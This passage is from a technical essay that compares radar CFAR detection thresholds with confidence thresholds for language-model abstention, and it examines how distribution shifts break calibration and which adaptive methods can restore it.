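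The error is reversed on the other side of the edge, where the cell under test is in clear air and half of its reference cells are in rain with ten times the noise power. The threshold averages 45 times the local noise instead of 8.25 times. False alarms fall to about 2.5 per billion cells, but the target that had a 48% chance of detection now has a 3% chance. An aircraft flying in clear air beside a storm could therefore go undetected.

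### One target hiding another

A second target among the reference cells also inflates the average. With 16 reference cells and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, k is 21.9. An equally strong second target adds 1/16 of its power to the average, which raises the threshold by 21.9/16, or 1.37, times its power. Each target therefore hides the other, and stronger echoes don't help because they raise the threshold in the same proportion.

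With more reference cells, each one has less influence on the noise estimate. Finn and Johnson calculated that with 100 cells, a second target of equal average strength raises the signal strength needed for a 50% detection rate by only about 1 dB. But a much stronger neighbour can still mask a weak target, and a row of 100 cells is more likely than a shorter one to cross the edge of a storm.

### Other ways to estimate the noise

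Engineers have developed several variants for these two situations. Greatest-of CFAR averages the reference cells on each side of the cell under test separately and uses the larger average. In the storm example, the larger average nearly always comes from the rainy side, and the false-alarm rate is about 0.4% instead of 2.1%. The rate still exceeds the intended 0.1% because the estimate is effectively an average of only ten cells, while the multiplier is designed for the larger of two comparable averages.

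Greatest-of CFAR adds little detection loss in uniform noise. Rohling (1983), in *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations*, put the extra loss at 0.24 dB with 16 reference cells, and lower with more cells. But the method makes masking worse, because it always uses the side with the stronger readings, even when a second target produces them.

Smallest-of CFAR uses the smaller average. If a second target is on one side, the estimate comes from the other side, so the target in the cell under test remains visible. The method fails when there are targets on both sides, and it also fails at clutter edges. In the storm example, it takes its estimate from the clear air and gives a false alarm in about 34% of cells just inside the rain.

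Order-statistic CFAR, which Rohling introduced in the form now in common use, does without averages. It sorts the reference readings from lowest to highest and multiplies the one at a chosen rank r. As with the ranked scores that set a threshold for a language model, it matters only how many readings are larger, not how much larger they are. For exponential noise, the multiplier k satisfies

P_FA = product of (N − i)/(N − i + k), for i from 0 to r − 1

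which again doesn't involve the noise power.

Wireless Pi's *Cell Averaging CFAR (CA-CFAR)* gives an example with eight reference cells. Five contain noise, with powers from 0.9 to 1.2, and three contain echoes from other targets, with powers of 9.5, 11 and 12. The echoes raise the average to 4.7, although the noise is close to 1. The fourth-lowest reading is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the three echoes were a thousand times stronger.

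The method tolerates up to N − r other targets, so a lower rank protects better against masking. Rohling recommends a rank of about three-quarters of N, which would be the sixth reading in this example. That reading is 9.5, one of the echoes, because a rank of six out of eight tolerates only two other targets. But at a clutter edge, if r is below half of N, the chosen reading can come from the clear air even when the cell under test is in the rain.

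MathWorks simulated two targets four cells apart, with 9 and 81 times the power of the noise. With ten reference cells and a design false-alarm rate of 1%, k for cell averaging was 5.85. The stronger target alone added about 47 times the noise power to the weaker one's threshold, and cell averaging never detected the weaker target in 100,000 trials. Order-statistic CFAR with a rank of 5 detected it in 58% of trials. Both methods always detected the stronger target.

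*The Variably Trimmed Mean CFAR Detector for Nonhomogeneous Background* (Tonguz and Kassam, 1990) compared three of the methods with 24 reference cells and a design false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the clutter-edge test, half of the reference cells contained clutter ten times as strong as the receiver noise. In the tests with several targets, all had the same average strength, about 32 times the noise. Order-statistic CFAR used the 21st reading.

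| | Cell-averaging | Greatest-of | Order-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate at a clutter edge | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Detection rate with three other targets nearby | 34% | 28% | 64% |
| Detection rate with four other targets nearby | 26% | 22% | 41% |

With no other targets nearby, cell averaging would detect this target about 78% of the time. Order-statistic CFAR still works well with three other targets nearby, but a fourth lowers its detection rate by 23 percentage points. The method bases its threshold on the 21st-ranked reading, and only three readings rank above that one, so a fourth echo tends to push the chosen reading up to the level of a target.

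In these figures, order-statistic CFAR performs worse at clutter edges than its reputation suggests. Purdue University rates it "good" at edges, the same as greatest-of CFAR, but its false-alarm rate there is 1.3%, which is 13 times the design value. When 12 of the 24 cells are in clear air, the 21st-lowest reading overall is only the ninth-lowest of the 12 clutter readings, so it understates the clutter.

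Rohling also argues that order-statistic CFAR is better in uniform noise, the case for which cell averaging was designed, because it can use a longer row of reference cells without as much trouble at edges. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, order-statistic CFAR with 24 cells has an average threshold of 21.6 times the noise, so it slightly outperforms cell averaging with 16 cells, whose threshold averages 21.9 times the noise. That comparison is fair for a radar that has to work in patchy clutter. If the noise is uniform, however, an engineer can give cell averaging 24 cells too, which lowers its average threshold to 18.7 times the noise, 0.63 dB below that of order-statistic CFAR.

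### The assumptions behind the constant rate

Cell-averaging CFAR assumes that the reference cells have the same noise level as the cell under test, that they contain no targets, and that their readings follow a distribution the engineer knows except for its scale. A language model's wrong answers need not satisfy any of these assumptions. The formula for k also treats the readings as independent. If neighbouring readings tend to rise and fall together, 20 cells contain less information than the formula assumes.

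Gradual changes in the noise have little effect. Finn and Johnson considered a radar with cells 15 metres long, testing a cell 30 kilometres away with 20 reference cells on each side. The furthest reference cells are 300 metres from the tested cell, or 1% of its range. Even if clutter power falls with the cube of distance, it changes by about 3% over those 300 metres. The assumption that the cells have equal noise therefore fails mainly at sharp boundaries, such as coastlines and the edges of storms.

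The second assumption is reasonable when targets are rare, as aircraft are in most of the sky. It fails in a busy harbour or in heavy traffic, where a car radar's reference cells may contain several vehicles. This normally raises the threshold, so the radar misses targets rather than producing extra false alarms.

The third assumption, that the shape of the noise distribution is known, is easier to overlook because the radar measures the noise level itself. It takes the shape from theory. Tonguz and Kassam prove that the false-alarm rate stays constant for any distribution if only its scale varies. But the engineer still needs to know the shape to choose a multiplier that gives the intended rate.

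Finn and Johnson calculated how the false-alarm rate changes when the assumed shape of the noise distribution is wrong. Ground clutter can include a steady echo as well as a fluctuating one, and the steady part makes the readings vary less around their average, so a smaller multiplier is enough. They set the multiplier for a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million, assuming the steady part had twice the energy of the fluctuating part. When the steady part was absent, the rate rose to 3.3 in 100,000, or 3,300 times the design value, even though the radar was still adjusting its threshold to the measured noise level.

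Sea clutter can also push the false-alarm rate far above the design value, because waves produce occasional spikes much stronger than the average. Suppose the probability that clutter power exceeds x is exp(−√(2x/μ)), where μ is still the average. A radar that measured μ perfectly and set its threshold at 13.8μ, for a design rate of one false alarm per million cells, would get about one in every 190. More reference cells would not help, since the estimate of the average is already exact. The engineer needs a multiplier based on the distribution of sea clutter, including its rare spikes.

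## How a language model's errors shift between calibration and use

A language model's errors are not stationary, because their confidence scores vary with the subject, the software settings and the version of the model. This alone doesn't rule out borrowing from radar, since radar noise isn't stationary either and engineers developed CFAR to cope with that. But a radar can measure its current noise without knowing where the targets are, because nearly every cell is empty and the average of the neighbouring cells is usually a good estimate. A chatbot's operator can record the score of every draft answer just as easily, but the noise consists only of the scores of wrong drafts, and someone has to check the answers to identify those.

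Harder questions raise selective risk even if the false-alarm rate stays at the level the operator set. If wrong answers also start to score higher, the false-alarm rate rises too, and a guarantee like FactTest's no longer holds.

### Similar neighbours

CFAR relies on nearby cells having similar noise, but questions have no natural order. The last twenty questions a chatbot received came from different people and may range from tax law to football.

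An operator could instead group questions by subject. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) shows why some grouping is necessary. Two error detectors that read a model's internal state worked well within most subjects, but their AUCs were only 0.57 and 0.60 when the researchers pooled the subjects.

However, even a good measure of similarity between questions may be a poor guide to whether the answers are reliable. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list of options, as software might when routing a customer's message. They measured how far each new input was from familiar ones in the model's internal representation. A score based on this distance alone had an AUC of 0.54 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.50 for one with 4 billion. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and the models gave confident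 wrong answers to some knowledge questions that resembled familiar ones.

### No targets among the neighbours

Radar targets are usually rare, but the "targets" among a chatbot's recent drafts are correct answers, which may be in the majority. Their share also varies with the type of question. *HalluScan* (2026) found a hallucination rate of 93% on scientific questions and 2.5% on commonsense ones.

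Suppose an operator sets the threshold a fixed distance above the average of recent scores. Scores for wrong and right answers follow bell curves centred at 0 and 2, each with standard deviation 1. When 40% of answers are right, the average score is 0.8, and a threshold 0.48 above it gives a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 76%. If easier questions raise the share of right answers to 80%, the average rises to 1.6 and the threshold to 2.08. The detection rate drops to 47%, so the system withholds more than half of the right answers because the model has become more accurate. If the operator had instead started with the easier questions and a 10% false-alarm rate, a shift to the harder ones would lower the threshold and raise that rate to 32%.

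A fixed threshold avoids this particular mistake, but the operator can't tell from the average score whether the threshold is still valid. The average could also rise from 0.8 to 1.6 if the base rate stayed the same but the wrong answers' average score rose from 0 to 1.33. The original threshold of 1.28 would then have a false-alarm rate of 52%, compared with 10% if only the base rate had changed.

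An operator who knew the shapes of the two curves could tell these cases apart by looking at the whole spread of scores. That depends on the last of the CFAR assumptions.

### A distribution known up to scale

Radar engineers know the shape of receiver noise from theory, but no comparable theory predicts the distribution of scores for a language model's wrong answers. A study of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search, shows that this distribution can change in much more than scale between calibration and use.

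Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, scored answers by how closely their meaning matched the retrieved documents, and a low score suggested an error. For each dataset, Sinha used known errors to set a threshold that would catch 95% of them, which in the terms used here is a false-alarm limit of 5%. The errors in Natural Questions were synthetic, made by swapping answers between questions on similar topics. The other three datasets contained errors written by language models.

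| Dataset | Source of the errors | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped answers | 4.2% | 100% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 3.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 | 5.5% | 12% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 5.5% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate stayed close to its limit everywhere, as the conformal theory predicts. But on HaluEval, the system could meet the limit only by withholding every right answer too. The swapped answers were about something else and matched the documents poorly, while ChatGPT's errors typically reworded the documents with a detail wrong. The WikiBio figure is imprecise because only about 19 of its 238 texts were accurate.

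Because Sinha set a new threshold for each dataset, these results show a loss of separation, not the effect of an outdated threshold. That effect can be estimated from the reported averages and standard deviations. On Sinha's scale, where higher means more suspicious, synthetic errors averaged 0.493 (standard deviation 0.02) and ChatGPT's averaged 0.332 (standard deviation 0.14). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the threshold set on the synthetic errors would miss about 84% of ChatGPT's. The average fell by a third while the standard deviation grew sevenfold, so rescaling the threshold, as CFAR does, would not have corrected for both changes.

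GPT-4o-mini did better than the matching score at judging the HaluEval answers. It passed 93% of the right ones and 33% of the wrong ones, while the matching score would have passed only about 22% of the right ones at a similar false-alarm rate. Token probability is also weaker on real errors than on deliberately inserted ones. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) found thresholds at which at least 95% of flagged answers were wrong in every test with inserted errors. But on 875 answers that people had marked, token probability had an average AUC of 0.58, and a combined score reached 0.64.

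### Topic and difficulty

Changes of subject have had very different effects on thresholds. Saeed and colleagues calibrated thresholds for a selective risk of at most 10%, using a method much like COIN's, and then tested them on nine kinds of changed input with three training runs of each model. When the score was the probability of the chosen option, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests and the larger one in 5. With a learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the best two, the smaller model exceeded it in 5 tests and the larger one in 3.

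On some tests, no confidence threshold could have made the model's answers reliable. The smaller model sorted banking requests into 77 categories with 18% accuracy, compared with 73% on the familiar tasks before any further training. On that set and one of financial news, even the most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) rescaled P(True) for small open models using TriviaQA, then applied a threshold to it on PopQA, which has more obscure questions. Under Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule with t = 0.75, the threshold scored worse than an instruction to reply with either an answer or "I abstain", which led the models to abstain on 91% of questions on average.

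A change of dataset can even reverse how a confidence score ranks right and wrong answers. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that average token probability had an AUC of 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA but 0.32 on CoQA's conversational questions. Wrong answers on CoQA usually scored higher than right ones, so a stricter threshold would tend to raise selective risk. With the same model, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.80 on both datasets, but with Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.81 on TriviaQA to 0.60 on CoQA.

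Some transferred thresholds fail by being too cautious. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold from the difficult MMLU-Pro test made Qwen and Gemma abstain on every question in ARC, a set of school science questions. The system also answered nothing when the researchers moved from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, but adding TriviaQA questions to the calibration set did not help, so the change of dataset may not have been the cause.

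Claims of poor transfer can also depend on the measure. *HalluScan* reports F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 when thresholds were moved between subjects with many errors, and 0.06 when they were moved to commonsense questions. The low score mostly reflects how rare errors were on the commonsense questions. F1 is high only if a detector finds most errors and is usually right when it flags one. Only 2.5% of the commonsense answers were wrong, so a detector that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 0.05 on them, compared with 0.96 on the scientific questions.

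Thresholds have transferred well between datasets in several cases. *CARE* (2026) set thresholds to keep omissions from medical summaries within a 15% limit, then moved them between datasets in 20 combinations. Omissions stayed within the limit in 19 combinations and reached 15.5% in the other. The original thresholds had a safety margin that absorbed much of the change between datasets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds for long answers on the LongFact dataset and applied them to FactScore, where error rates remained broadly in line with the targets.

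When conditions are the same in calibration and use, a threshold reliably produces the abstention rate it was set for. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split test sets in half and set a threshold on one half for a chosen abstention rate. The rate on the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the chosen rate on average.

### Inference settings

Operators often change how they run a model without retraining it, for example by adjusting the temperature or by quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured what such changes do to a conformal threshold. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using every combination of three quantization levels (16, 8 and 4 bits) and four temperatures (0.5,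 1, 1.5 and 2). Temperature affected only the probabilities of the listed options, since the models didn't write free text.

The threshold in this audit determines which answer options go into a prediction set, not whether the model answers. The set contains every option with a high enough probability, and the target was for 90% of sets to contain the right answer. The researchers ran each model at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, using thresholds calibrated under each of the 12 settings in turn. The table gives the share of sets that contained the right answer, averaged over the eight models.

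| Benchmark | Calibrated under the same setting | Calibrated under other settings, average | Calibrated under the worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, the sets contained about seven options on average with the matching threshold and fewer than three with the worst mismatch. To see why, suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives one option a probability of 0.40 and six others 0.10 each. If the threshold admits anything above 0.05, all seven are in the set. At a temperature of 0.5, the favourite's probability rises to 0.73 and the others' fall to 0.045 each, so only the favourite remains.

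Doula and Mühlhäuser didn't test abstention, but the same arithmetic applies. A system with an abstention threshold of 0.6 would withhold the favourite at a temperature of 1 and give it at 0.5. An operator who calibrated at 1 and then ran the model at 0.5 should expect more answers, both right and wrong, and so a higher false-alarm rate. The opposite change would cause needless abstention. Since all the answers' probabilities move in the same direction, their ranking would probably change much less, so AUC could stay almost the same while the false-alarm rate moved far from its target.

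The size and direction of the effect varied between models. On DBPedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 94.6% with mismatched thresholds, above the target, while Gemma-2-2B averaged only 79.9%. Results were most sensitive when the models were used at low temperatures. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the models at 4 bits, mismatched thresholds on MMLU-Pro averaged 84.2% across all four temperatures.

They conclude that quantization and temperature can each cause failures on their own. The averages don't establish this for quantization, because nine of the 11 mismatched settings also differ in temperature.

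### A replaced model

Further training can invalidate a threshold with little effect on accuracy. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained models on a series of tasks without updating their prediction-set thresholds. For Llama-3 8B, the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting level.

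One round of training the smaller Pythia-1.4B on the sentiment of film reviews cut this share from 87% to 34% on an unrelated task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on that task changed by only two points, though at 30% it was no better than guessing among three options. In the Pythia experiment, changes in accuracy explained 18% of the variation in these losses, while changes in the distribution of scores explained 89%. These scores are the probabilities that the model gives to the right options, so an operator can't compute their distribution without labels.

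Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared models that score research proposals before and after an upgrade. Developers use similar judges to mark answers, so a change in the judge can affect calibration even if the answering model stays the same. The upgrade from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 improved the separation between sound and flawed proposals, but it also raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation, so a better detector can still need a new threshold.

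After an upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, a language model judge gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Any threshold would have accepted or rejected nearly all of them together. The upgraded judge could still tell good code from bad, so the problem was specific to the task.

Zhang and Yang also tried converting old scores to new ones with a single rising curve. This corrected the average but accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. The upgrades had partly reordered the proposals, which adjusting the scores' scale or level cannot reproduce.

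An upgrade also changes which questions count as noise. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an old model got right and its successor got wrong. The new model's confidence best predicted these errors on multiple-choice questions and simple maths. On harder maths and programming tasks, comparing the two versions' token probabilities added useful information more often. No signal was best for every update, so an operator can't rely on low confidence to find the new errors.

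Users may not know when a model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) tested several Claude models through Anthropic's web interface, which showed no fixed version numbers, so it had to rely on the displayed model names and the time of each test to identify them.

### New users and misleading inputs

There is less evidence on what happens when a system's users change. The nearest measurements concern language. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated confidence on maths problems in some languages and tested it in others. Its method had a calibration error of 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities. This is fairly reassuring about translation, but new users may also ask about different topics.

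Saeed and colleagues changed the mix of topics in a set of news articles until the most common was 10 or 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The smaller model remained more accurate than on the familiar tasks, but the larger model's accuracy was 86% with the most uneven mix, compared with 91% on the familiar tasks. Counting the topics the models predicted, which requires no labels, detected 95% to 99% of such changes, but it can't show whether a model is making more errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify satellite images, found that confidence didn't reveal this either. As the images became more distorted, abstaining on the least confident 10% eventually stopped improving accuracy.

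Inputs can also change in ways that cause more errors. When Saeed and colleagues added an option that nearly duplicated an existing one, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 73% to 59%, while the larger model's fell only from 91% to 90%. When they removed the right option, so that every possible answer was wrong, their full method, calibrated for a 10% selective risk, still answered about 60% of the questions with each model. With the simpler learned score, the larger model answered 83%. The researchers made these changes by a fixed procedure, and someone who searched for inputs that produce confident errors could presumably cause more of them.

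### Agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching for files, editing them and running tests. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that reliable confidence in each step doesn't guarantee reliable confidence in the whole run. Suppose a run has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and one wrong step makes the run fail. If the errors are independent, about 60% of runs succeed. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of runs, 95% succeed, and if no run contains more than one error, only 50% do. The agent's confidence in each step could be perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

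*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found calibration errors between 0.26 and 0.31 for a standard ReAct agent, depending on whether the researchers used the lowest, average or last confidence in the run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that pooling confidence scores from all steps mixes the agent's ability to foresee failure with task difficulty and progress through the run. A threshold chosen from pooled steps might therefore stop working when the agent receives longer or harder tasks, even if that ability hasn't changed.

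Checking for this takes a lot of work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that each labelled example requires a complete run, including the model's computation, its tool use and a human judgement of the result. FactTest needs 59 errors for a 5% false-alarm limit. Each would come from a failed run, and the operator would have to collect a new set after any change that affects the errors' scores.

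## Thresholds that adapt to the question or to recent errors

CFAR computes each radar cell's threshold from the cells around it. The methods below do something similar for language models, using labelled questions from the same group, questions with similar content, the same questions rerun under other settings, or the questions users asked most recently. Unlike radar's reference cells, these questions need labels, which someone has to supply either once before launch or continually afterwards.

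### One threshold per group

Suppose the answers that clear a threshold are wrong 4% of the time on easy questions and 16% of the time on hard ones. If half of the answers are to each kind of question, selective risk is 10%. If hard questions later account for three-quarters of the answers, it rises to 13%, although the model is no worse at either kind. Separate thresholds that hold each kind to 10% would prevent this increase.

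*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* describes such a method, HG-CRC:

1. Sort the calibration questions into nested groups: all questions, then subjects, then easy, medium and hard questions within each subject. Drop any group with fewer than 30 questions.
2. Divide δ, the acceptable chance of a bad threshold, by the number of groups. With five groups and a δ of 5%, each group gets 1%.
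3. Start with the smallest groups. For each one, choose the loosest threshold whose Clopper-Pearson bound on selective risk is within the target. If none passes, the group has no threshold.
4. Set each larger group's threshold using only the questions that its smaller groups would leave unanswered, because no others will reach it.
5. Compare a new answer with the threshold of its smallest group. If it falls short, try the next larger group, and abstain if it fails at every level.

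The researchers tested HG-CRC on ARC's science questions with a 10% target, using 500 random splits into calibration and test questions. ARC has no subject labels, so only the levels of difficulty mattered. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with detection and false-alarm rates worked out from its base rate of 87.4%:

| | One threshold | HG-CRC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 85% | 48% |
| Selective risk | 7.0% | 1.8% |
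| Detection rate | 90% | 54% |
| False-alarm rate | 47% | 7% |
| Splits over the target | 11% | 0% |

HG-CRC was much stricter than a 10% target requires, and it withheld nearly half of the correct answers. With the single threshold, risk exceeded the target in 11% of splits, more than the 5% allowed by δ. The paper attributes this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for sets of any size. A more likely cause is that the method tests 100 candidate thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes, which would also weaken COIN's guarantee. Measured risk also varies by chance in a finite test set, which could explain some of the excess.

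Grouping helped more when the mix of questions changed. The researchers set one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. Qwen's selective risk exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with that threshold, but in none when each difficulty level had its own. However, they had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score, so each level was just a range of that score, and using separate thresholds was nearly equivalent to using one stricter threshold. A test that defined difficulty by another model's score provides better evidence. In that test, the single threshold failed in 31% of trials and the separate thresholds in 2%.

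Smaller groups contain more similar questions but fewer marked answers. For a 10% target at 95% confidence overall, each group needs at least this many confident answers without a single error:

| Groups | Error-free answers per group | Total if the groups don't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 |
| 5 | 44 | 220 |
| 20 | 57 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 73 | 7,300 |

The paper's minimum of 30 questions is therefore too low for five groups. Even 30 right answers out of 30 wouldn't justify a threshold.

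A radar engineer faces a similar choice between a long row of reference cells, which may cross the edge of a storm, and a short row, which measures the noise less precisely. But a radar still works with four cells, while a group of questions with too few marked answers gets no threshold of its own and has to use the threshold of the larger group that the operator was trying to divide.

For a new group, a few hundred labels can be enough. With 25 labeled ARC questions, Llama-3.1-8B couldn't answer any questions within the 10% target. It answered 28% with 50 labeled questions, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. Pooling those 500 with labeled questions from the harder MMLU-Pro test lowered the answer rate to 42%. In much the same way, radar reference cells inside a storm raise the threshold for a cell in clear air.

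A new prompt can also require new labels. When the researchers asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, selective risk was 20%. A threshold set on answers to the new prompt reduced it to 7%, but the answer rate fell from 67% to 36%.

### Weighting questions by similarity

A system can also do without fixed groups and look up the calibration cases most similar to the new one. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, introduced this for text generation, where the threshold decides which tokens the model may choose from. Their software stores the model's internal state before each token of existing texts, together with a score for how far down the model's ranking the actual next token came. When the model writes something new, the software finds the 100 closest stored states and gives each a weight

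w = exp(−distance²/τ)

where τ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The weighted scores then determine the threshold for the next token.

If all the neighbours are distant, the method restricts the model's choices less. It reserves a weight of 1 for the possibility that the new case is worse than every stored one. If the 100 weights add up to only 5, this reserve is a sixth of the total, or 17%. That exceeds a 10% error target, so the method lets the model choose from its whole vocabulary.

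With a 90% target, the nearest-neighbour method permitted a set of tokens that included the right one 83% to 91% of the time in translation and 94% to 97% in general text. It permitted 15% to 59% of the vocabulary. An earlier method, which grouped tokens by the model's uncertainty, included the right token at least 99% of the time but permitted 88% to 99% of the vocabulary.

No extra labeling is needed here because the next token of an existing text is the label, but factual answers don't come with labels. The guarantee is also weaker than for exchangeable data. Coverage can fall short by the weighted average difference between the distributions of the stored cases and the new one, which nobody can measure without knowing the right answers.

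Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, point out that Ulmer and colleagues chose their weights by a rule of thumb, and instead calculate weights using unmarked questions from the new subject area. They convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to tell the old, marked questions from the new ones. If the two sets are the same size, an old question that the classifier gives an 80% chance of being new has a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and one with a 20% chance has a weight of 0.25. The weighted questions determine one threshold for the whole new area.

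On MMLU, this kept coverage closer to its target than an unweighted threshold did, especially when the old and new subjects were very different. Bai and Jin also extend SCoRE to such shifts. Both methods, like FactTest's extension for covariate shift, can correct for an increase in the share of tax questions, but not for a change in tax law that makes the model's old answers wrong.

Weighting also can't supply information that the old questions lack. In the HG-CRC experiments, weighting MMLU-Pro questions by their similarity to ARC raised Llama's answer rate on ARC from 29% to 38%. Using 500 marked ARC questions instead gave a rate of 70%.

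### Taking the strictest threshold

An operator who doesn't know a model's current temperature or quantization can choose a threshold for the worst case. Doula and Mühlhäuser, whose audit showed how badly mismatched settings can affect prediction sets, propose MAXTHR, a rule that computes a threshold for each of the 12 settings and always uses the one that admits the most answer options. If the current setting is one of the 12, the prediction sets contain the right answer at least as often as the target requires.

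The equivalent for abstention is the highest confidence threshold. Suppose four settings need thresholds of 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.88. The system would always use 0.88, so in the first setting it would needlessly withhold every answer with confidence between 0.55 and 0.88.

Like MAXTHR, greatest-of CFAR uses the larger of two noise estimates. But both estimates come from current readings, so its threshold drops when the noise does, while MAXTHR's stays at the worst case permanently.

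At 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, MAXTHR's sets on MMLU-Pro contained the right answer 92% of the time, averaged over eight models. They held 7.5 of the ten options on average, compared with 7.1 for a threshold matched to the setting. The difference is small partly because, for several models, the low temperature was the worst case, so MAXTHR's threshold was almost the same as the matched one. At a higher temperature, MAXTHR would probably admit many more options than necessary.

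Doula and Mühlhäuser's second rule, LATENT-ROBUST, estimates the setting from the model's output. It counts how many options each of the 12 thresholds would admit for the current question. A classifier uses these counts to list plausible settings, and the rule applies the most cautious of their thresholds. This resembles CFAR more closely, because it estimates current conditions from unlabelled readings.

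It also produces larger sets than MAXTHR. To keep the total error rate at 10%, the rule allows 5% for leaving the true setting off the list and 5% for the thresholds, so every threshold has to be more conservative. On MMLU-Pro, its sets held 8.6 of the ten options on average. With Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, they held 10.8 of the 14 categories, compared with 6.0 for MAXTHR and 3.5 for the matched threshold.

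SHIFT-JEV, Saeed and colleagues' full system for models choosing from fixed options, also falls back on a stricter threshold. It stores examples from each familiar kind of input and assigns a new input to the kind with the nearest examples. If the input is too far from all of them, or an alarm indicates that the mix of inputs has changed, the system uses the stricter of two thresholds, one from the familiar tasks and the other from two additional tasks that serve as practice for unfamiliar inputs.

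With a 10% target, SHIFT-JEV exceeded the permitted selective risk in 4 of 27 tests with the smaller model and 6 of 27 with the larger one. Removing the step that assigns inputs to thresholds did not change these counts. Applying the stricter threshold to every input reduced them to 3 and 2, but also lowered the larger model's answer rate on the changed inputs from 60% to 53%. Saeed and colleagues found this simpler rule only after analysing their results, so it needs a separate test. With a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV answered almost nothing on changed inputs.

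SHIFT-JEV can also retrain the model when a marked batch of new inputs arrives. It keeps the retrained version only if accuracy on held-out examples improves significantly, and it sets a new threshold on another 160 marked examples. It offers no guarantee for shifts it has no marked examples of.

### Learning from recent errors

If someone keeps marking answers after launch, the threshold can respond to each result. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a rule for prediction sets that requires no assumption about how the data change:

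a_next = a_now + g · (a_target − error)

Here a_target is the permitted error rate and g is the step size. The error is 1 if the last prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The working value a_now determines the next threshold, and a lower value makes that threshold more cautious.

For abstention, an operator could count an error whenever the system gives a wrong answer. The threshold would be the loosest one at which wrong answers made up no more than a share a_now of all calibration questions, and the system would abstain on everything once a_now reached zero. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, a short run might look like this:

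| Outcome | Error | a_now before | a_next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer given | 0 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Wrong answer given | 1 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| Wrong answer given | 1 | 0.060 | 0.015 |
| Abstained | 0 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Right answer given | 0 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

One wrong answer lowers a_now as much as nine questions without a wrong answer raise it. If errors continue, a_now reaches zero and the system abstains until a_now rises again, so wrong answers can't exceed 10% of all questions for long.

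For prediction sets, Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate after T outcomes differs from the target by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (gT)

where a₁ is the starting value. With their step size of 0.005 and a start of 0.1, this equals 181/T, so it takes 18,100 outcomes to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target. A larger step shortens the wait but makes the threshold swing between too strict and too loose. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods and adapts to shifts of unknown size.

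Like any average, this one can hide large differences between subjects. The average would hold even if the confidence score were useless, because the system would abstain for a while after its errors.

Gibbs and Candès tested their rule on stock-price volatility. It kept coverage close to 90% over two-year periods, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed rule failed. The next day's market data automatically showed whether each forecast was right. A chatbot's answers have no such automatic check, and users can't rate an answer it withholds. The rule above still works, since an abstention never counts as an error, but the operator doesn't learn whether the abstention was necessary.

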